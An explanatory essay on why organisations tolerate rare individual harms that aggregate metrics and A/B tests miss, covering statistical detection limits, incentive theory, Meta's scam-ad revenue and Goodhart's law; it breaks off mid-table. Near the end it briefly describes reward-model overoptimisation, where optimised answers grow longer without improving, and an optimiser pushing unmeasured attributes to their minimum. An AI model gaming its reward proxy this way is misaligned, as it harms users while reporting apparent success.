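# Why systems tolerate individual harms that do not move their performance metrics

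## How can people be badly harmed while the average stays the same?

An aggregate metric is a single number, such as an average, a total or a rate, that summarises many people or events. Examples include daily visits, revenue per user and parcels sorted per hour. Companies, public agencies and developers of AI models steer by such numbers because nobody can review what happened to each of ten million users. An aggregate metric can hold steady, or improve, while a few of the people it covers lose their savings or their health. Motives explain some of this, but much of it is arithmetic that applies equally to well-meaning organisations.

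Most of these numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the thing someone cares about. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure whether AI systems are ethical, describes measurement as assigning a number to a single aspect of an object, as height in centimetres stands in for a person's size. A search company wants to know whether people found what they wanted but cannot observe this directly. Harry Shum, then head of research and development at Microsoft's search engine Bing, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no perfect measure of user satisfaction exists, so Bing uses proxies, and that with powerful machine learning the choice of proxy strongly influences which results people get. On consumer services the usual proxy is engagement, meaning how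 much people use the product, as measured by visits, time spent, clicks, replies and returns.

Companies use proxies to make decisions mainly through A/B tests. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) calls these tests the standard way to evaluate a change to a user-facing system before deployment. Software randomly assigns each user to the existing version (A, the control) or the changed version (B, the treatment), computes the metric for every user, and compares the two groups' averages. Because assignment is random, a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the change. The gap estimates the average treatment effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between people who get the change and people who do not.

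Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, report that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run more than 20,000 online experiments a year, and *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* notes that most people never notice they are in one. The platforms that Kohavi and colleagues describe produce first results within minutes and automatically abort an experiment if a key metric drops too far. This protects users from harms that lower a key metric.

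### Dilution

In an invented example, 60% of a service's users come back on any given day. Its owners then make a change that slightly improves the service for 99.8% of users, whose daily return rate rises from 60% to 61%. The other 0.2% are harmed so badly that they never come back. The new average is 0.998 × 61 + 0.002 × 0, or 60.88%. The metric has risen by 0.88 points, so anyone judging by it would launch the change.

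The people who left lower the average by their share multiplied by their loss: 0.002 × 60 points, or 0.12 of a point. On a service with 100 million users, they number 200,000. The owners could drive away up to one user in 61, about 1.6%, and the small gain among the rest would still offset the loss.

A return rate also doesn't measure how severe a harm is. The most a person can do to lower the rate is stop returning, so someone who closes an account in irritation and someone who ends up in hospital both go from 60 to zero and affect it equally.

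Nor does harm always make people leave. A user who loses money on bad advice may keep the service out of habit. Another may come back far more often than before, because the harm is itself a compulsion to use the product, or because a fault forces people to keep trying. Here is the same example with only the behaviour of the harmed 0.2% altered:

| What the harmed 0.2% do | Their effect on the average | Total change in the average |
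|---|---|---|
| Leave for good (60% to 0%) | −0.12 points | +0.88 points |
| Return as often as before (60% to 60%) | none | +1.00 points |
| Return much more often (60% to 95%) | +0.07 points | +1.07 points |

An organisation that had to pick one of these three changes, and picked by the return rate, would take the last one.

Something like the bottom row has happened at Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) reports that a bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on advertisements that looked relatively good next to the bad results. Bing's executives measured progress by query share and revenue. The harm was small, a frustrating search session, but it made these metrics look much better. Kohavi and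 colleagues concluded that a team that took them at face value would deliberately degrade its own product.

To fix this, they made sessions per user the key metric instead, reasoning that satisfied users come back more. That seems right for a search engine. But sessions per user is closely related to the return rate in the table, and Kohavi and colleagues still treat more frequent visits as "usually a strong sign that the treatment is useful" in their 2020 overview. That is usually true, but if some people use a product compulsively, the users at 95% would look like its best customers.

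### What it would take to notice

Suppose someone at the invented service suspects the change drives people away and looks for the 0.12-point loss in the data. Averages vary by chance, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. With 10,000 users in each arm of the test and a yes/no outcome near 60%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about 0.69 points. The loss is less than a fifth of that. Only about 20 people in the treatment arm belong to the harmed group.

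The tool for planning around this is power analysis. Ekstrand, Kluver, Higley and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials*, define power as the likelihood that an experiment of a given size detects an effect of a given size as statistically significant, and they give 80% as the common target. At the usual 5% significance level the number of users needed per arm is

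(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.0012² ≈ 2.6 million,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance (two-sided) and 80% power. The size of the effect enters as a square. A harm of the same kind that struck 0.1% of users, half as many, would need four times the sample, over 10 million per arm.

Experiments at Bing, Google and LinkedIn commonly reach more than a million users, according to an overview by Kohavi and colleagues. But even a million users in each arm would give only about a 41% chance of flagging the 0.12-point loss. Companies also size their tests by what matters commercially. The same overview gives the example of a 0.5% relative fall in revenue, which a site with billions in annual revenue must be able to detect because missing it would cost tens of millions of dollars. The loss in the invented service is smaller, a 0.2% relative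 fall.

A worse problem is that the real test shows only the net result, +0.88, which is the gain minus the loss. To measure the loss separately, the owners would need a third version of the product that delivers the benefit without the harm, and if they could build that, they would launch it.

Small tests also mislead simply because they have too few users. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) warns that underpowered experiments can give "false confidence about lack of negative effects". A test with 10,000 users per arm would usually find "no significant harm" whether or not the change harmed two users in a thousand, so that result is very weak evidence that the harm is absent.

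Counting bad events directly, instead of inferring them from a return rate, helps a good deal, but detecting changes in rare events still takes a lot of data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for estimating prevalence, or how common a problem is, for content that breaks a platform's rules. In three policy areas, the system needs between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. It also measures prevalence by views, not by people. The share of daily users who saw at least one violating item would be closer to a count of people affected, but the paper leaves a full treatment of that measure to future work.

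### Why a perfect experiment does not count the harmed

More users fix the wobble. They do not fix the netting, and this turns out to be a limit in principle.

The fraction harmed is the share of people whom a change leaves worse off than they would have been without it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this the fraction negatively affected. It depends on how each person would fare under both the old version and the new one, but an experiment shows only one of these outcomes for each person.

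With a yes/no outcome such as returning tomorrow, users come in four kinds. Some would return under either version and some under neither. Some would return only under the new version, so the change helps them, and some only under the old one, so the change harms them. Write p0 for the return rate in the control group and p1 for the rate in the treatment group. Then p0 is the always-returners plus the harmed, and p1 is the always-returners plus the helped. Subtracting one from the other gives

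p1 − p0 = helped − harmed.

An infinitely large experiment would pin down the left side exactly and leave both terms on the right unknown. What it does supply is a range:

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

The lower limit holds because the average can fall by that much only if at least that many people lose out. The upper limit holds because every harmed person would have returned under the old version and does not return under the new one, so the harmed cannot outnumber either of those groups. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, credit Gadbury and colleagues (2004) with first deriving these limits for randomised trials.

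If p0 = 0.60 and p1 = 0.61, which is close to the invented service, the fraction harmed can be anywhere from 0 to 39%. At the low end, the change helps 1% of users and harms nobody. At the high end, it helps 40% and harms 39%, while the other 21% return regardless. Both cases produce the same data, no matter how long the experiment runs. Nobody would believe that a minor redesign of a web page harmed 39% of users, but their only reason for doubting it is what they already know about web pages.

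"Harmed" here means worse off on the recorded outcome. The compulsive user whose return rate jumped to 95% therefore counts as helped, and refining the bounds will not change that. Kallus lists this among the limitations, noting that the outcome has to represent the impact people want to measure.

Information about users from before the test, such as their age, country or how long they have had an account, can narrow the range. Statisticians call these covariates. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives the example of a new interface that makes experienced users more productive but confuses newcomers and drives them away. Suppose half the users are newcomers, whose return rate falls from 30% to 25%, and half are experienced users, whose rate rises from 90% to 97%. The overall rates are again 60% and 61%. Applying the limits within each half puts the fraction harmed between 5% and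 30% among newcomers. Among experienced users it is between zero and 3%, since only 3% of them fail to return under the new version. Averaged over both halves, the range is 2.5% to 16.5%. Because the lower end is now above zero, the data prove that the change harmed some users.

Kallus estimated a lower limit on the fraction harmed using real data on French jobseekers, comparing re-employment within six months under private and public counselling. Switching from private to public had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well do it, particularly if it also saved money. The lower limit was zero without covariates, but when the jobseekers' characteristics were included, both the limit and the lower edge of its confidence interval were above zero. Some people who would have found work under the private programme would therefore not find it under the public one. The method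 cannot identify these people, for the same reason that it cannot produce an exact fraction. Kallus suggests starting with the kinds of people for whom the average effect is negative.

Liang and Wu show that splitting users more finely never widens the true range, although with a finite sample the estimates become less reliable as the number of groups grows. The range narrows to a single number only if, for every kind of user, the outcome under one of the two versions is certain in advance, which is almost never the case. Researchers who publish an exact fraction add an assumption that no data can test, such as that a person's two possible outcomes are statistically independent once the covariates are known.

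For rare harms there is a more practical limit. Covariates help when the harm clusters in a group that the organisation has recorded. The scorecards in Kohavi and colleagues already highlight segments where the effect departs from the average, and they have caught things that way, such as code that failed in one version of a browser. If the unlucky 0.2% are spread evenly over ages, countries and browsers, though, every segment improves and the lower limit stays at zero. What marks these people out may be an illness, a debt or a bad month, and no field in the database holds it. (A worst-group measure, which scores the subgroup that fares worst, has the same dependence on somebody naming the subgroup first.)

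A later paper, *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026), splits harm into the part that a treatment causes directly and the part that it causes through a side effect, but it can still give only ranges for each part, even with data from randomised trials. It also constructs a case in which each pathway, taken alone, harms half the population, yet nobody ends up worse off overall. One of its examples is a lung cancer trial in which adding the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy improved survival, while severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients, compared with 65.8% in the placebo group. If we apply the formula to those two rates, the share of patients who had a severe event that they would have avoided without pembrolizumab is between 1.4% and 34.2%.

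Some people doubt that the fraction harmed should guide decisions at all. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two definitions of harm. Counterfactual harm compares a person's actual outcome with the one they would have had otherwise. Interventionist harm means choosing a treatment whose expected result, given what is known about the patient, is worse than the alternative's. Only interventionist harm depends entirely on quantities that experiments can measure. They argue that it also fits medical practice better, because a doctor who picks one of two equally good treatments has met the standard of care even though some patients would have done better on the other.

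Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add a demonstration that counting the harmed can send a decision-maker round in a circle. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis:

- Untreated, one-sixth die within a year and the rest stay as they are.
- On strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant disease.
- On weak antibiotics, one-sixth recover cleanly and five-sixths develop a less resistant form.

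Suppose a switch between treatments is acceptable if at least as many patients gain as lose. This rule allows a switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong antibiotics to weak ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. The rule allows this cycle because it ignores how much each patient gains or loses. Ranking treatments by expected utility, an average that scores each outcome by how good or bad it is, cannot produce a cycle.

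This is a sound objection to "minimise the number harmed" as a rule for choosing, but it doesn't justify relying on the return rate. Expected utility works only if the scale includes the harm and ranks death well below inconvenience. A metric that records only whether people came back the next day doesn't do this. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), a reply to Mueller and Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, Sarvet and Stensrud maintain that both sides will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. Both would presumably object to a product that ruins two users in a thousand so that the others visit slightly more often.

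### Harm that never enters the comparison

Dilution hides harms that are in the data. Harms can also be missing from the data, even when they are common, because nobody measured the outcome, the people hurt were not included, or the harm occurred after measurement ended. A larger sample would not reveal these harms.

Outcomes can go unmeasured even when a platform has many metrics. Kohavi and colleagues describe platforms that compute more than a thousand for every experiment, and their examples are page views, clicks, revenue, subscriptions, response times and crashes. Software generates all of these automatically as it runs. But users sleep, or act on dangerous advice, outside the software, so a platform has to ask them or follow them up to find out whether they did.

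Researchers who set out to measure harm also have trouble linking their measurements to what happens to people. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers on the ethics of AI systems. They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its training data, to a harm that users later experienced. A typical measure is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language, which doesn't show how reading them affected anyone. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The review covers published computing research, mostly up to 2023, so companies may have better measures internally.

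An average can also miss harm to people who are not in the data. An A/B test on a messaging product averages over its users. A user may use the product to defraud someone who has never opened it, and the test would have no data on that victim. Kallus raises the related case of an experiment that enrols an unrepresentative sample. Analysts can reweight the results if recorded characteristics explain who is missing, but otherwise they cannot correct for the absence using the data alone.

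Harm can also spread from one arm of a test to the other, which statisticians call spillover. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that users in a control group engage with posts that their friends in the treatment group have liked or commented on. *Measuring service level learning effects in search via query randomized experiments* notes that search engines rank items partly by past clicks, so one user's treatment can change the results that many later users get. If a change makes everyone's feed worse because its effects also reach the friends of those who received it, both averages fall together, and the difference between them can stay at zero however large the damage. Assigning whole countries to one version or the other keeps most friends in the same arm, but it shrinks the sample from millions of users to a few dozen countries.

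The last reason is that a test can end before the harm appears. Kohavi and colleagues write that the final result of an online experiment usually rests on one to two weeks of data, because teams want to move on to the next idea. Companies know this can miss slow outcomes, so they look for early indicators and sometimes keep a holdout, a group left on the old version for longer, to check whether the long-term numbers diverge. Li and colleagues mention a slow harm in endoscopy, where clinicians' own diagnostic ability declined significantly after they came to rely on AI assistance. A two-week test can detect a crash or a confusing button, but it would have missed this decline because it would have recorded only the clinicians' performance with assistance.

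Even a harm that eventually reduces revenue can continue long after an A/B test fails to detect it. Greg Linden (2012), recalling his time at Amazon, describes pop-up ads that won their A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and, with it, revenue.

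## Why do organisations keep optimising measures they know to be incomplete?

Amazon's managers can hardly have believed that only short-term revenue mattered, yet the pop-up ads stayed on the site for months. The standard economic explanation for such behaviour does not require ignorance or malice. It comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which examines how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them.

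### The multitask model

Their leading example is a school that considers paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Since a teacher's attention is limited, a bonus for scores gives the teacher a financial reason to spend less time on anything else.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. An employee puts effort t1 into a task that the employer measures and effort t2 into one that it doesn't. At a software company, t1 might be work that raises daily use, and t2 might be checking whether a new feature hurts anyone. The effort costs the employee

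½(t1² + t2²) + 0.5·t1·t2.

Because of the squares, each further hour on a task is more tiring than the last. Because of the final term, work on one task also makes the other more tiring. The employee gets satisfaction worth 1 per unit of effort on either task, with no bonus at all, and the employer adds a bonus of b per unit of t1. The employee therefore picks t1 and t2 to maximise

(1 + b)·t1 + t2 − ½(t1² + t2²) − 0.5·t1·t2.

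At the best choice, a little more effort on either task brings in exactly what it costs:

1 + b = t1 + 0.5·t2

1 = t2 + 0.5·t1

Solving the two equations gives t1 = (0.5 + b)/0.75 and t2 = (0.5 − 0.5b)/0.75. Each extra unit of measured effort reduces unmeasured effort by half a unit. The last two columns below show the total value to the employer, first when a unit of either task is worth 1, then when a unit of the unmeasured task is worth 3.

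| Bonus b | Measured effort t1 | Unmeasured effort t2 | Value if both tasks are worth 1 | Value if the unmeasured task is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An employer who watches only t1 sees performance triple, but over the same range the organisation's value, shown in the last column, falls by a quarter. At b = 1 the employee does no checking. They still care about it as much as before, but they are so busy with the first task that the effort of even a little checking would outweigh the satisfaction it gives them.

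Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the bonus that is best for employer and employee together, counting the employee's effort as a cost. If v1 and v2 are what a unit of each task is worth to the employer, their formula becomes, in this example,

b = (v1 − 0.5·v2) / (1 + 0.75·r·σ²),

where r is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the random error in the measure of task 1. With a perfect measure (σ² = 0) and both tasks worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 2, it is zero. Above that it is negative, which in practice usually means zero, because people who can lower their measured output at no cost would simply collect the payment for doing less.

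Weak incentives can be best even when the measure is perfectly accurate, because strong ones draw effort away from tasks the employer can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home renovation seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder on a deadline bonus would save time by taking less care. They prove that if the job is worthless without that care, and any attention given to one task is taken from the other, the best contract pays a fixed sum.

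This advice depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. If the employee in the example got no satisfaction from task 2, t2 would be zero whatever the bonus, and the employer might as well pay for t1. The advice also requires that work on one task make the other harder. If the 0.5 in the cost function were −0.5, work on one task would make the other easier, and raising the bonus from 0 to 1 would increase unmeasured effort from 2 to 2.67.

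Strong incentives also make sense when the person who receives them owns the assets that neglect would damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned branches typically get no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who wears out the kitchen has to pay for a new one, but ownership is a much weaker safeguard against harm to other people.

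The other remedy is to split the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another the tasks that are hard to monitor. Companies with separate growth and safety teams do roughly this. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker may always be able to work faster by taking less care. When a growth team decides what to launch, it also determines much of what the safety team must deal with. The two teams then argue over individual cases, and the outcome depends on which one bears the burden of proof.

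Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment in Chinese factories. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, they wrote that the theory was decades ahead of the data and that the economic costs of ordinary bonus schemes remained largely unknown. The model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Other people's losses and short horizons

In the school and renovation examples, the employer wants the unmeasured work done, but a company may not. If harm falls on people who can't make the company pay for it, then v2, the value of that work to the employer, can be close to zero however much the work matters to everyone else. With v1 = 1, v2 = 0 and a perfect measure, the formula gives a bonus of 1, and unmeasured effort drops to zero. The company has set its incentives correctly for its own interests. It may know that its metric is incomplete and have no financial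 reason to complete it.

Product teams also work to shorter deadlines than the company does. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report on the software that chooses what people see online, describes a common system called "objectives and key results". Each team gets a goal and a few numbers that define success, usually over one or more quarters or a full year, and pay and recognition may depend on reaching them. Investors in businesses funded by advertising also like to see usage grow every quarter. A change that leaves users more satisfied after a year can reduce daily minutes of use in its first weeks and so look like a failure. A team that keeps the change risks its bonus for a benefit that may arrive after the next review.

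This is plausible, and the report draws on people who have worked in the industry. But outsiders can't check how far the claim holds for a particular company because, according to Moehring and colleagues, no platform discloses the metrics it uses to judge these teams.

### When the measure replaces the goal

Real managers may forget that a measure is partial, a possibility the multitask model leaves out. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) gave the name "surrogation" to the tendency to act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a manager responsible for improving customer satisfaction starts to treat the survey score as satisfaction itself, and makes decisions that raise the score without helping customers. This mistake about what the measure was for differs from Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that lose their value once people aim at them.

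In two experiments by Choi and colleagues, surrogation was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when it depended on several measures of the same goal. In a further study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation. Discussing the strategy without having a say in the choice may not help, according to the summary by Akinyele (2019) in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*.

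Later work suggests that the pay result is not explained by greed alone. ERIM's *Surrogation*, an abstract in a seminar listing from a management research institute in Rotterdam, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to produce surrogation, even with no pay attached. It also reports support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the real goal in mind. If so, cutting the bonus would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. This also makes it worth asking whether some businesses would do better not to survey their customers at all, a question behind Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026).

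In Akinyele's own experiment, 80 online workers played the part of managers. Performance pay produced significantly more surrogation than fixed pay, but it made no detectable difference whether the imagined company had a rigid or a flexible culture. That null result deserves little weight, because the 80 people were split across four conditions and reading about a culture in a short case is a poor substitute for working in it for years. This whole line of research is similarly removed from real firms. It shows that people make the mistake in experiments, but it is much harder to show that the mistake led to any particular corporate decision.

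### What Meta was prepared to lose

Staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had measured the harm and put a figure on how much revenue they could give up to reduce it. Reuters described the company's internal documents in November and December 2025, in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints.

Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Scam ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and the company estimated that it showed users 15 billion of them a day.

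Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If the only choices were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, that threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning an honest business did 19 times as much damage as leaving a fraudster in place (0.95 divided by 0.05). But Meta could also charge suspected fraudsters more in its ad auctions. It then sold fewer scam ads at higher prices, which recovered part of the lost revenue.

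In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," wrote the manager in charge. Meta had estimated internally in November 2024 that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried higher legal risk. The cap was about 4% of that amount, and it also included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake.

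Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, and said the company had since arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Another figure in the documents partly supports this. Meta aimed to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a far bigger change than 0.15% of revenue. A company-wide cap would have been compatible with that target only if Meta expected other advertising to replace nearly all of the lost revenue.

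Stone added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The fall in reports is hard to interpret because people who never get an answer may stop reporting. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

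### Who has to prove what

Meta required much less evidence from people who wanted to advertise than from staff who wanted to remove them. A person needed little more than a user account with a name and a birthdate to start advertising. Meta blocked a small advertiser for financial fraud only after the account had received at least eight flags, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being removed.

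A/B testing favours growth features over safety measures in any company that relies on it. A growth feature can launch if the key metric rises and nothing else falls significantly, and a rare harm will seldom produce a significant fall. A safety measure tends to reduce usage or revenue immediately, which is what the test measures best, while its benefits go to a small number of people whom the test doesn't track. Its advocates therefore have only vague evidence of the benefit to set against a precise measurement of the loss.

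At Meta, they sometimes lost even with good evidence. In 2024 the company estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. After what staff described as "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), the team paused its work and Meta disbanded it. The company also shelved other anti-scam measures that had looked effective in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

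In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in the previous month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies behind them, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, but wanted to check first that ad growth staff wouldn't object. Stone said that these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

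The staff had counted the violations, tried a remedy and seen it work, so neither surrogation nor a gap in the data can explain much of this.

Meta made a similar calculation about checking every advertiser's identity. It estimated that the checks would cost roughly $2 billion and that turning some advertisers away could lose it up to 4.8% of its revenue. In its own tests, the checks immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required them, but Meta chose to check all advertisers only where the law compelled it to. When it blocked unverified ads in Taiwan, its systems showed them more often in other countries, and staff noted that both the harm and the revenue had moved there.

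Some of this caution is defensible. Wrongly banning a small business can ruin it, and Stone is right that identity checks won't stop every fraud. He also said higher auction prices for suspected scammers had slightly reduced ad revenue, so Meta accepted some loss. But concern about wrongful bans doesn't explain why Meta was more lenient with advertisers who spent more.

### Doesn't a bad reputation cost more?

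One could object that companies already lose revenue when they hurt people, because customers leave and tell others why. On this view, a firm does not need to measure harm, since harm will eventually reduce its revenue, as it did with Amazon's pop-ups.

Meta's documents partly support this. Fear of losing business did influence enforcement, but it mostly protected people whose displeasure could cost the company money. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities or major brands. These scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, and so threatened engagement and revenue. Meta classed scam ads in general as "low severity", a matter of bad user experience.

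When an ordinary customer leaves, a company loses only what it would have earned from that customer, who may have lost far more. Mike Lavery, a former Canadian army officer, lost about $28,000 to a cryptocurrency scam run from a former colleague's hijacked Facebook account. If a service earned $50 a year from each user and Lavery closed his account, the service would take about 560 years to lose as much as he did. To lose that much in one year, it would need about 560 users to leave because of what happened to him.

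They would also have to blame the platform, and victims of fraud may well blame the fraudster, a friend or themselves first. The colleague, a recruiter for the Canadian air force, told Reuters that "people were being harmed because they trust me". She estimated that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports before it took the account offline, by which time at least four other military colleagues had lost money.

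In other cases, people can't tell that anyone has served them badly. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it, as with a repair that may not have been necessary. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who relied on an agent's choice got only a noisy signal of what the alternative was worth, so they had difficulty telling whether it was a good one. Fear of losing future business discourages dishonesty, as the paper notes, but customers won't leave because of dishonesty they haven't detected.

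Reputation works well as a check on a payment app that fails for a tenth of its customers on a Friday evening, because those customers notice, know which company is responsible, and are numerous enough to matter. But the failure would also show up in the return rate by Monday, so the company's existing metrics would have caught it anyway.

Neither its metrics nor the fear of losing customers gives a company much reason to act when only two in a thousand users are harmed, or when those harmed never trace their loss to the company. Some of those people keep using the product. Meta's ad system personalises ads by interest, so users who click on one scam ad tend to be shown more, according to the company's documents.

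## What does harder optimisation do to whatever the metric leaves out?

Software that searches for the ads each person will click on shows more scams to people who fall for them, without anyone at Meta having to decide that it should. The harder such software searches, the more it matters what its metric leaves out.

Harder optimisation can lead to two different failures, which people often confuse. In one, the metric never measured the harm at all. For example, a hospital might judge its wards by how quickly patients go home. That figure has never recorded whether a patient has someone at home to change a dressing, so a ward can harm people who live alone while the figure stays accurate about everything it counts.

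The figure may also have been a fair sign of good care, because patients who recover well leave early. If managers then press the wards to shorten stays, doctors start to discharge people who are still ill, and the metric no longer tracks recovery.

The hospital can discover that second problem by rechecking an old assumption, for instance by comparing lengths of stay with readmissions. It has no such assumption about the patients who live alone, so somebody has to think of them.

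### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. A central bank may notice that two quantities have moved together for years and try to steer one by controlling the other. But the relationship depended on how people behaved before the bank intervened, and they may now behave differently.

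Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a broader claim at about the same time. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it monitors. His example was school achievement tests, which can be good evidence of what pupils know until raising the scores becomes the purpose of teaching. Only Campbell mentions damage to the activity itself, and so to the pupils.

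The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing audits of British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." All three statements are about measures that become unreliable, so they don't cover a harm that the measure left out from the start.

### Four ways for a measure to go bad

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that people had been calling Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines them, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, explains the first two more fully. The examples of harm below are invented.

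Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the metric and the goal. Suppose a hospital group promotes the ten surgeons with the lowest death rates out of several hundred. Some of the ten are excellent and some had a lucky year, so a patient who travels a long way to see one of them may get an ordinary surgeon. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest of the four types of Goodhart to correct, because a statistician can adjust extreme scores back towards the average.

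Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a metric into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among people who play a game for up to an hour a day, those who play longer may well enjoy it more. But a designer who searches for ways to maximise playing time will eventually find features that keep a few people up until four in the morning. Those people may be miserable, and data from people who play for an hour or less would not show this.

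In causal Goodhart, the metric and the goal are correlated, but changing the metric does not change the goal. The hospital's short stays are an example, because patients can leave once they recover, but sending them home sooner does not make them recover. AI developers have a similar problem with reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

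In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the metric on purpose. Suppose a marketplace ranks products by star rating, so sellers can gain by cheating. The seller of a dangerous heater buys five hundred five-star reviews, and a family buys the heater because it is ranked first.

### What happens to an attribute that the metric omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens when a metric is right about everything it includes but leaves something out. Their model makes five assumptions:

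- People care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses some of them up.
- Each attribute has a minimum, below which it can't fall.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes only J of them, where J is less than L.
- An optimiser keeps improving the proxy until it gets as high as it can go.

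Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final. The optimiser reduces omitted attributes simply to free resources. It gets none of the satisfaction that an employee in the multitask model might get from unmeasured work.

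Suppose a company has nine units of staff time. It spends a units on new features, b on keeping the service fast, and c on helping people whose accounts criminals have hijacked. The true value of its work is √a + √b + √c. The square roots mean that each further unit spent on the same thing adds less. The proxy metric is √a + √b, because nobody has included hijacked accounts in it. At the start, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 3, which leaves four units idle. Assume the optimiser uses the idle time before it takes any from c.

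| Stage | a | b | c | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
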